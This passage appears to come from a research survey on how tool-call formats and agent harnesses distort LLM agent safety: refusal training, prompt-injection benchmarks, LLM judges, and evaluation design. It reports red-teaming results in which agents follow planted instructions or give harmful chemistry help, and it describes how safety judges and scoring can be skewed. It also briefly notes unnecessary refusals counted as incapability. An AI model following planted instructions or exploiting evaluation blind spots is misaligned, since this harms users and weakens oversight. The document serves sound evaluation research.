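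Xie and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 14,000 of these safety examples (about 6.5% of the mix) and 200,000 examples of helpful tool use. They report that both models became much safer in multi-step tasks and when the harm came from a tool result, with little loss of helpfulness.

An older dataset, ToolAlign, shows why training on examples of refusing with tools may not be enough. It raised refusals of directly harmful requests that needed one tool call from about 75% to 82% for Llama and to 98% for Qwen. But both models' refusal rates were at least 65 points lower in multi-step tasks, and a lack of such examples can't fully explain that drop. Part of it may be due to harder tests, because the single-step and multi-step results seem to come from different benchmarks.

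The 75% figure is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a schema strongly cues models to act. These models had refused most harmful requests when a tool was available, without any special training. If the cue works only in some settings, it must be competing with other factors, such as how obvious the harm is or how many calls the agent has already made.

In ToolSafety's multi-step examples, the agent makes ordinary calls before it declines, so a model trained on them learns that it can refuse after making a call. But these examples all begin with an innocent request, so a model that learns from them to reject a harmful tool result may not learn to stop halfway through a task that was malicious from the start. Xie and colleagues describe robustness checks for other languages, sampling methods and jailbreak prompts, but not for other tool formats.

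Refusals learned in training may not carry over from one format to another. Zhang, Lu and Li found that ordinary refusal training helped little once a grammar forced models to write code.

### Training on many formats

Another remedy is to vary the format during training. The K2-Horizon developers did this mainly to improve tool use. In the middle stage of training, 40% of tool definitions were in XML, 40% in Markdown and the rest in JSON. Half of the calls were in XML, and the rest were in JSON or a typed version of XML. The developers hoped the models would learn what tools mean instead of overfitting to one syntax.

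They also randomised the rest of the interface in their search and tool-use data. The same task could appear with different tool names, argument names, argument orders, descriptions and result formats. The agent submitted its answer through a tool in some versions and wrote it as text in others.

Training on varied formats alone might not make a model safer, and could make it less safe. If nearly all the examples show an agent acting rather than refusing, a model that sees them in nine formats may learn that every tool format is a cue to act. For the model to refuse across formats, developers would have to vary the format of the refusal examples too.

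The safety results for *K2-Horizon* can't show whether the variety helped, because the developers ran all the agent tests in one harness and don't break the results down by format. They could probably have broken them down, since they measured function-calling accuracy across six combinations of definition and call formats. Fixing a bug that hid some argument details raised that accuracy from 74.65% to 76.98%. The bug shows that converting a definition to another format can remove information without anyone noticing, which would spoil a safety comparison.

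Training on many formats didn't make the largest K2-Horizon model refuse consistently. In chat, it averaged 0.976 out of 1 on tests of refusing harmful content. As an agent, it fully refused 58.2% of 194 directly harmful requests. The two figures come from different requests and scoring methods, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of tools. But the developers conclude that refusal training in chat "transfers only partially" to actions with tools.

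The differences between types of agent task are more informative, because the harness was the same throughout. The model fully refused 84.3% of direct requests in a general category that included fraud and other misuse of tools, 30.0% of malicious file-system tasks and 23.1% of requests to run malicious code. Notation can't easily explain such a wide range. The developers think the model detects danger mainly from explicit words about attacks, and misses it when the harm lies in the action itself. This explanation is also based on training, but it concerns the content of the refusal examples rather than their format.

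Model size doesn't seem to be the reason either. Each of the six K2-Horizon models, which range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, gave substantial help with at least 69.2% of the malicious code tasks. Results on the file-system tasks also suggest that the training recipe is the reason, since another developer's model, GLM-5.2, refused 85.0% of those tasks in the same harness.

Meta varied the format of tool results when it trained Muse Glimmer. Some were in XML, some in Markdown code blocks, some between brackets or other symbols, and some after the word "Observation". In its agent data, Meta also put a security notice and special markers around material from outside sources, so that the model would learn to distrust that material. During reinforcement learning, the model lost reward if it carried out an attacker's instruction and gained reward for finishing the user's task.

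This addresses a problem from the previous section, where models seemed to trust tool results because such results are usually accurate. It is unclear whether it worked. In a version of AgentDojo with 949 attack scenarios, an attacker that could revise its attempts succeeded against Muse Glimmer in 28.4% of cases, compared with 25.6% for Gemma4-31B and 40.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. Muse Glimmer's rate ranged from 27.8% to 29.9% across levels of reasoning, but Meta doesn't report it for different wrappers. Without versions of the model trained on a single wrapper or without the markers, we can't tell how much the variety of wrappers or the markers contributed.

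### An experiment that would test the explanation

The finished models above differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training format. A better test would start with one base model, which hasn't yet learned to refuse, and train several copies of it. Each copy would get the same harmful requests, the same number of refusals and the same harmless tool-use tasks. Only the formats would change:

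| Harmless tool use taught in | Refusals taught in | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| JSON only | Chat only | Does JSON become a cue for acting? |
| XML only | Chat only | Does XML become the cue instead? |
| JSON, XML and Markdown | Chat only | Does variety without refusals spread the problem? |
| JSON, XML and Markdown | Chat and JSON | Do refusals carry over from one tool format? |
| JSON, XML and Markdown | Chat, JSON, XML and Markdown | Do refusals in several formats carry over further? |

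Researchers would test every copy in JSON, XML and Markdown, and in a format that no copy had seen during this training, such as Python-style signatures and calls.

The most direct test is to compare the copy that learned tool use only in JSON with the copy that learned it only in XML. If training examples turn a format into a cue for acting, the JSON copy should refuse least with JSON and the XML copy least with XML. If both refuse least with JSON, the cause is more likely to be JSON itself or what the base model had already learned about it. Pretraining data contains a great deal of JSON, so it would help to repeat the test with two invented notations.

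A copy that learned refusals in three tool formats might refuse well in those formats just because it had practised them. If it also refused more in the held-out Python format than the copy that learned refusals in JSON alone, that would be evidence that it had learned a more general lesson.

As in other format comparisons, researchers would need to pair each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one and count attempted tool calls regardless of the format they are written in.

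K2-Horizon would be a convenient starting point. Its developers have released the training data, the code and checkpoints from every stage of training, for models as small as 0.9 billion parameters. Agent examples enter the training only in the middle stage, so researchers could start from the last checkpoint before that stage.

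## How can format distort a safety evaluation?

If a harness can't parse a harmful tool call, the call doesn't run, and an evaluation that only checks for harm scores the result the same as a refusal. A format that a model writes badly can therefore look safer than one it writes well, even if the model attempts harm equally often in both. Format can also affect a safety score by influencing the model that judges the transcripts. Switching harnesses usually changes many other things along with the format.

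### Unreadable calls that count as safe

Take an invented example. A model receives the same harmful requests twice, once with instructions to write its calls in JSON and once in XML. Both times it refuses 40% of the requests and attempts the other 60%. The harness can read 98% of the JSON calls but only 60% of the XML calls. The outcomes, as shares of all requests, are:

| Outcome (invented figures) | JSON | XML |
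|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Harmful call executed | 58.8% | 36.0% |
| Harmful call attempted but unreadable | 1.2% | 24.0% |

An evaluation that reports only the middle row makes XML look 22.8 percentage points safer, even though the model tried to do harm equally often in both formats.

The 36.0% figure correctly measures how often a company's current product would cause harm, because the failed calls did not run. But it is a poor guide to what would happen after a small change. Suppose the harness reported each error and the model tried once more, with the same chance of writing a readable call. Executed harm would rise to 50.4% with XML and 60.0% with JSON, and the gap between the formats would shrink to 9.6 points.

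A common remedy, leaving out unreadable outputs and reporting harm as a share of the rest, can also mislead. Most harnesses can read refusals because they are ordinary text, so nearly all the unreadable outputs are attempted calls. In the example, 76% of the XML outputs are readable, and 36.0 / 76.0, or 47.4%, of those are harmful. With JSON the share is 58.8 / 98.8, or 59.5%, so XML still looks 12.1 points safer. The remedy would remove the whole error only if refusals and harmful calls were equally likely to be readable.

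Leaving out malformed outputs can also make a model look more harmful than it is, because a harness that expects a call at every turn may treat a written refusal as malformed. The remaining tasks may also differ between formats. If long arguments with many quotation marks break one format more often, that format's score will mostly reflect the simpler tasks.

### Two readings of a published figure

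The choice of denominator matters in real results. Pan and colleagues define the attack success rate on InjecAgent as a share of valid outputs. For Llama-3.1-8B without a safeguard, they report a valid rate of 36.8% and an attack success rate of 22.6%, so the attack succeeded in 0.368 × 0.226, or about 8.3%, of all attempts. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding rates are 87.6% and 26.8%, which gives 23.5% of all attempts. The two models look about equally vulnerable among valid outputs, but Qwen looks almost three times as vulnerable among all attempts, mainly because the harness could parse more of its output.

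However, the published figures don't seem to fit the definition. Every valid rate in the comparison, and every attack success rate but one, is a multiple of 0.2%, as shares of 500 attempts would be. A valid rate of 36.8% would then mean 184 valid outputs, and no whole number of successes out of 184 rounds to 22.6%. Nor does any whole number fit if the test used all 1,054 InjecAgent cases. But 113 successes out of 500 attempts is exactly 22.6%. The attack success rates may therefore be shares of all attempts, though averaging over several runs could also explain the mismatch. The two readings give very different results:

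| Reading of the attack success rate | Llama: all attempts | Llama: valid outputs | Qwen: all attempts | Qwen: valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of valid outputs, as defined | 8.3% | 22.6% | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Share of all attempts | 22.6% | 61.4% | 26.8% | 30.6% |

On the second reading, Llama followed the attacker in most of its valid outputs, twice as often as Qwen. SafeKeep helped Llama on either reading, since attack success among all attempts fell from 8.3% to 1.5% on one and from 22.6% to 1.8% on the other. But readers can't tell which model is more vulnerable without the raw counts.

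### How often calls break

Models can differ widely in how well they write the same format. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, all now old, on 70 challenges that involved hacking AI systems. The models had to put their Python code between XML-style tags. Some used mismatched opening and closing tags, nested tags wrongly, failed to escape special characters or stopped before the closing tag. The reported syntax error rates included 2.9% for o3-mini, 6.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 30.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 99.6% for Qwen's QwQ-32B.

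These rates appear to be shares of runs with at least one syntax error, not shares of calls, because the counts for most models add up to 700, the number of runs. A run could last 100 steps, so a model had many chances to recover. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 22 of the 70 challenges despite its errors, while Llama 3.3 70B had a much lower error rate (18.4%) and solved none. An error rate alone doesn't show how much a format held a model back. Dawson and colleagues also didn't test any other format, so some of the weaker models might have made just as many mistakes in JSON.

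*AIRTBench* measures capability, but evaluators also use such results to judge how much a model could help an attacker. Format errors can then make a model look less dangerous than it is. QwQ-32B solved only two challenges, but it had syntax errors in 697 of its 700 runs, so its low score is weak evidence of what it could do with a format it writes well.

### Harmless or unable to act

There are other ways for an agent to avoid harm without behaving safely. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight models that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments at which the next action could be safe or unsafe. In one, a user has asked the agent to download a song, and the screen shows a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user, and the unsafe action is to tap the subscription button. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant or writes a malformed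 action takes neither action.

On the 684 cases that a program could score, the results for four of the models were:

| Model | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

If any action other than the unsafe one counts as "harmless", AutoGLM 9B scores 90.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 92.1%, but Claude took the safe action three times as often. In a further test on 200 cases, the researchers removed the screenshots, so the models could no longer see what they were doing. On average, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while actions that were neither safe nor unsafe rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

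Leaving out the last column doesn't give a fair ranking either. When AutoGLM did something relevant, it acted safely 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% for Kimi. But AutoGLM did something relevant in only 28.5% of cases, and these may have been the easier ones. In a subset of 102 cases where the safe and unsafe actions were both taps on clearly separated parts of the screen, AutoGLM never took either action.

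The "neither" category includes more than failures of ability. Tang and colleagues found that 98 of its 2,390 outputs were requests for user guidance where the answer key expected a tap, and such requests are arguably safe. The category also combines malformed actions with well-formed but irrelevant ones, so the study can't show how much of the problem came from format.

A coding benchmark comes close to a real version of the invented example. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, put 13 models to work in realistic software projects that contained hidden risks, such as a planted instruction or a warning against an otherwise normal operation. They classed runs as safe, harmful or incapable. On 100 of the tasks, they ran every model in three harnesses, with the same starting files and the same judging process. The average results were:

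| Harness | Safe | Incapable | Harmful, all runs | Harmful, excluding incapable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 26.2% | 11.3% | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| LangGraph | 25.5% | 22.1% | 52.4% | 67.8% |
| Pi | 26.0% | 20.9% | 53.1% | 68.0% |

The paper doesn't report harm as a share of all runs, but it can be calculated because the three outcomes add up to 100%. Switching from the ReAct loop to LangGraph reduced this share by 10.1 points. Safe outcomes didn't become more common, and an increase in runs that Hu and colleagues classed as incapable accounted for the whole reduction. That class includes unnecessary refusals as well as failures, so the agents weren't always unable to act. The harnesses also differ in more than their call format, so the table shows how the scoring error arises in practice but doesn't identify its cause.

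### Judges can react to format too

Many evaluations use a language model to judge whether an agent's action was harmful. If that judge is affected by how the transcript looks, two formats can get different scores for the same behaviour. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested this with guards in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* by changing tags and tool names. They also tested guards in *ToolRosetta*, but there they changed the notation of the calls.

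They chose 64 steps from AgentDojo transcripts, half labelled safe and half unsafe. Each contained an `<INFORMATION>` tag around text from an outside source. In one edited version, they replaced the tag with `<UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT>`. In another, they replaced the name of the tool with a meaningless code, and a third version combined both edits. As a placebo, they changed only the spaces and line breaks in the JSON around the record. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged every version three times, with the versions in mixed order so that any drift in the service would affect them all. The changes from the original were:

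| Edit | Steps blocked, all 64 | Safe steps wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| New tag | −8.33 points | −16.67 points |
| Meaningless tool name | +11.46 points | +22.92 points |
| Both edits | −2.60 points | −5.21 points |
| Reformatted JSON (placebo) | −1.56 points | −3.13 points |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the edits changed only its false alarms. Its accuracy was 73.44% on the original records, 81.77% with the new tag and 61.98% with the meaningless tool names. Both effects remained after subtracting the placebo effect, though 64 steps is a small sample.

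The tag and name edits change content as well as format. The new tag marks the text more clearly as untrusted, and a meaningless name removes information about what the tool does. Only the placebo edit leaves the content unchanged, and its effect was small enough to be chance. The results are therefore better evidence for an effect of labels on a judge than for an effect of JSON layout.

The effects also depended on the judge. In the same experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, the new tag had no average effect and the meaningless names raised blocking by 1.04 points. The new tag changed a specialised guard's verdict on only 3 of the 64 steps.

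Like the *ToolRosetta* results, these findings are about judges, not agents. But researchers who compare formats can run into the same problem if they show a judge the raw transcripts. They can avoid it by converting every call to the same neutral description before judging, or by using a program to check the final state of the environment.

The study also shows why existing records are a poor substitute for an experiment. Across the full AgentDojo dataset, Haiku blocked 74.45% of the safe steps that contained the original tag and 0.37% of those without it, a gap of 74.08 points. Rewording the tag changed the share of safe steps it blocked by only 16.67 points. Replacing a tag isn't the same as removing it, which may explain some of the difference, but the steps with and without tags also differed in their requests, histories and arguments. For Luna, the gap in existing records was 10.48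 points, but rewording the tag had no average effect.

### A score belongs to a model and its harness

Two agents built on the same model can have very different safety scores. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, tested 14 combinations of six models and three harnesses. Their 128 cases each combine a legitimate task with a planted instruction, for example in a setup guide or a web page. Attack success ranged from 12.6% for GLM-5.2 in the Nanobot harness to 80.9% for Kimi K2.6 in OpenClaw. For the four models that ran in all three harnesses, it was:

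| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two frameworks. Bai and colleagues warn that a low attack success rate can also mean that the agent never reached the relevant tool. A general inability to act doesn't explain GLM's low rate in Nanobot, because GLM completed 92.9% of the legitimate tasks there and 95.3% in OpenClaw. Inability to act is a more plausible explanation for part of DeepSeek's improvement, because its completion rate fell from 94.5% in OpenClaw to 80.0% in Nanobot.

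The three harnesses also differ in their system prompts, tools and ways of storing information between steps, so the gaps can't be attributed to the tool-call format. The gap between harnesses was smaller in *SABER*, where average harm among capable runs stayed between 67.8% and 70.5% across its three harnesses and the ranking of the models changed little. One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues changed mainly the loop that runs the agent and kept the tasks and starting environment the same.

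*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) compared four GPT models on their own with the same models in five scientific harnesses. The test consisted of 50 requests to make a chemical more harmful, and an attack counted as successful if any of three replies was harmful. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful reply to 2% of the requests. The rate was 2% in the STELLA harness, 4% in CACTUS, 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. For the newer GPT-6-Luna, the rate stayed between 2% and 4% in every harness when the model was asked directly.

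Even so, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the direct requests when used alone, but only 8.7% in DrugAgent. Its average rate of harmful replies was low in both cases (2.7% and 1.3%), so an evaluation that measured only harm would have missed the drop in refusals. Lee and colleagues don't establish what the other replies contained, but they caution against relying on technical errors to prevent harm.

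The same study contains some evidence that tools were not the main cause. Under an attack that revises its requests after each reply, GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of requests on its own and 56% in Biomni. With Biomni's tools disabled, the rate was 60%. Disabling STELLA's external tools changed its rate from 54% to 52%, though STELLA kept a code interpreter it needs to write its final answer. If most of the effect remains without the tools, the format of the tool calls probably doesn't explain it. But removing tools also disrupts a harness in other ways, and the researchers call these tests exploratory.

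### A test that could isolate format

A sound experiment would keep the model, harness, tasks and permissions the same and change only the written format. Benchmarks don't usually do this. For example, *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) runs each model in the mode that matches its training, so the format changes along with the model.

The experiment would vary the format of tool definitions, calls and results separately, using JSON, XML and Python-style code, which gives 27 combinations. A smaller version would start with JSON everywhere and change one of the three parts at a time, which takes seven conditions. Shi and colleagues found that the parts of an interface can interact, so two more conditions would be worth adding, one with XML everywhere and one with code everywhere.

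A program should generate all the versions from one source, then parse them back to check that nothing has changed, including argument types, descriptions and required fields. The researchers should also save the exact text that reached the model, because a chat template can convert XML definitions back to JSON. Code-style calls should be single calls, not whole programs.

The model should be equally free to refuse in every condition, so the evaluation should make tool calls optional and use constrained decoding in all conditions or in none. Prompted calling is the simplest way to treat the three call formats equally, but the model may still have been trained more on one of them. A separate condition with native tool calling would show how closely the results resemble ordinary use.

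Each harmful request needs a closely matched harmless one to detect over-refusal. The harmless requests also show how well the model can use each format when it has no reason to refuse. For prompt injection tests, the controls should include tool results that contain no attack.

Researchers should then report these outcomes separately, each as a share of all attempts:

| Outcome | What it shows |
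|---|---|
| Refused | The model declined, in text or through a permitted form of refusal |
| Harmful call executed | The model tried, and the harness ran the call |
| Harmful call attempted but unreadable | The model tried, and the format stopped the call |
| Neither refused nor attempted | The model asked a question, gave up or did something irrelevant |

Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the comparison should classify the unreadable outputs, since a program that can't parse a call can't reliably determine what it was for. Adding the second and third rows gives the rate of attempted harm. If that rate is the same in every format and only the split between the two rows changes, format affects the agent's competence but not its willingness to act.

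An evaluation should also allow the same number of retries in every condition and report outcomes after the first attempt separately from outcomes after retries.

Finally, the score should give equal weight to each task, not to each call or step. In one set of AgentHarm records, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that harmful interactions averaged 7.29 steps and harmless ones 1.65. A specialised guard scored 0.902 on a standard accuracy measure (F1) when steps were weighted equally, but 0.719 when interactions were weighted equally. A format that leads an agent to make more calls per task could shift a score in the same way.

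### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose an experiment tests two formats on 176 harmful requests each, as many as Pan and colleagues used from AgentHarm. If the researchers treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With both rates near 50% and $n = 176$, the margin of error is about 10.4 percentage points. This exceeds the nine-point differences between SafeJudge and SafeKeep for Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 770 requests in each format.

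A paired analysis can do much better with the same data. Each request appears in both formats, so the researchers can compare the two outcomes request by request. Let $b$ be the number of requests that the model refuses only in the first format, and $c$ the number that it refuses only in the second. Requests with the same outcome in both formats don't affect the difference, which is $(b - c)/n$. Its margin is

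$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the two formats give different outcomes for 18 of the 176 requests, the margin is at most 4.7 points. If they differ on 35, it is at most 6.6 points. If the outcomes in the two formats were unrelated, about 88 would differ and the margin would return to 10.4 points. Pairing therefore helps most when changing the format leaves most decisions the same.

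Both formulas assume that the requests are independent. AgentHarm has four variants of each task on average, so 176 requests may represent only 44 tasks. If a model always responded the same way to every variant of a task, the unpaired margin would be about 21 points. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole tasks, variants included, to estimate the margin. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this for their 64 steps, which came from 58 interactions.

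Running each request several times reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't add new situations. It also makes the scoring rule more important. For direct requests to GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, Lee and colleagues found that 50.0% of replies were harmful, but 72% of requests got a harmful reply at least once in three tries. Either figure can be useful if the comparison uses the same one for every format.
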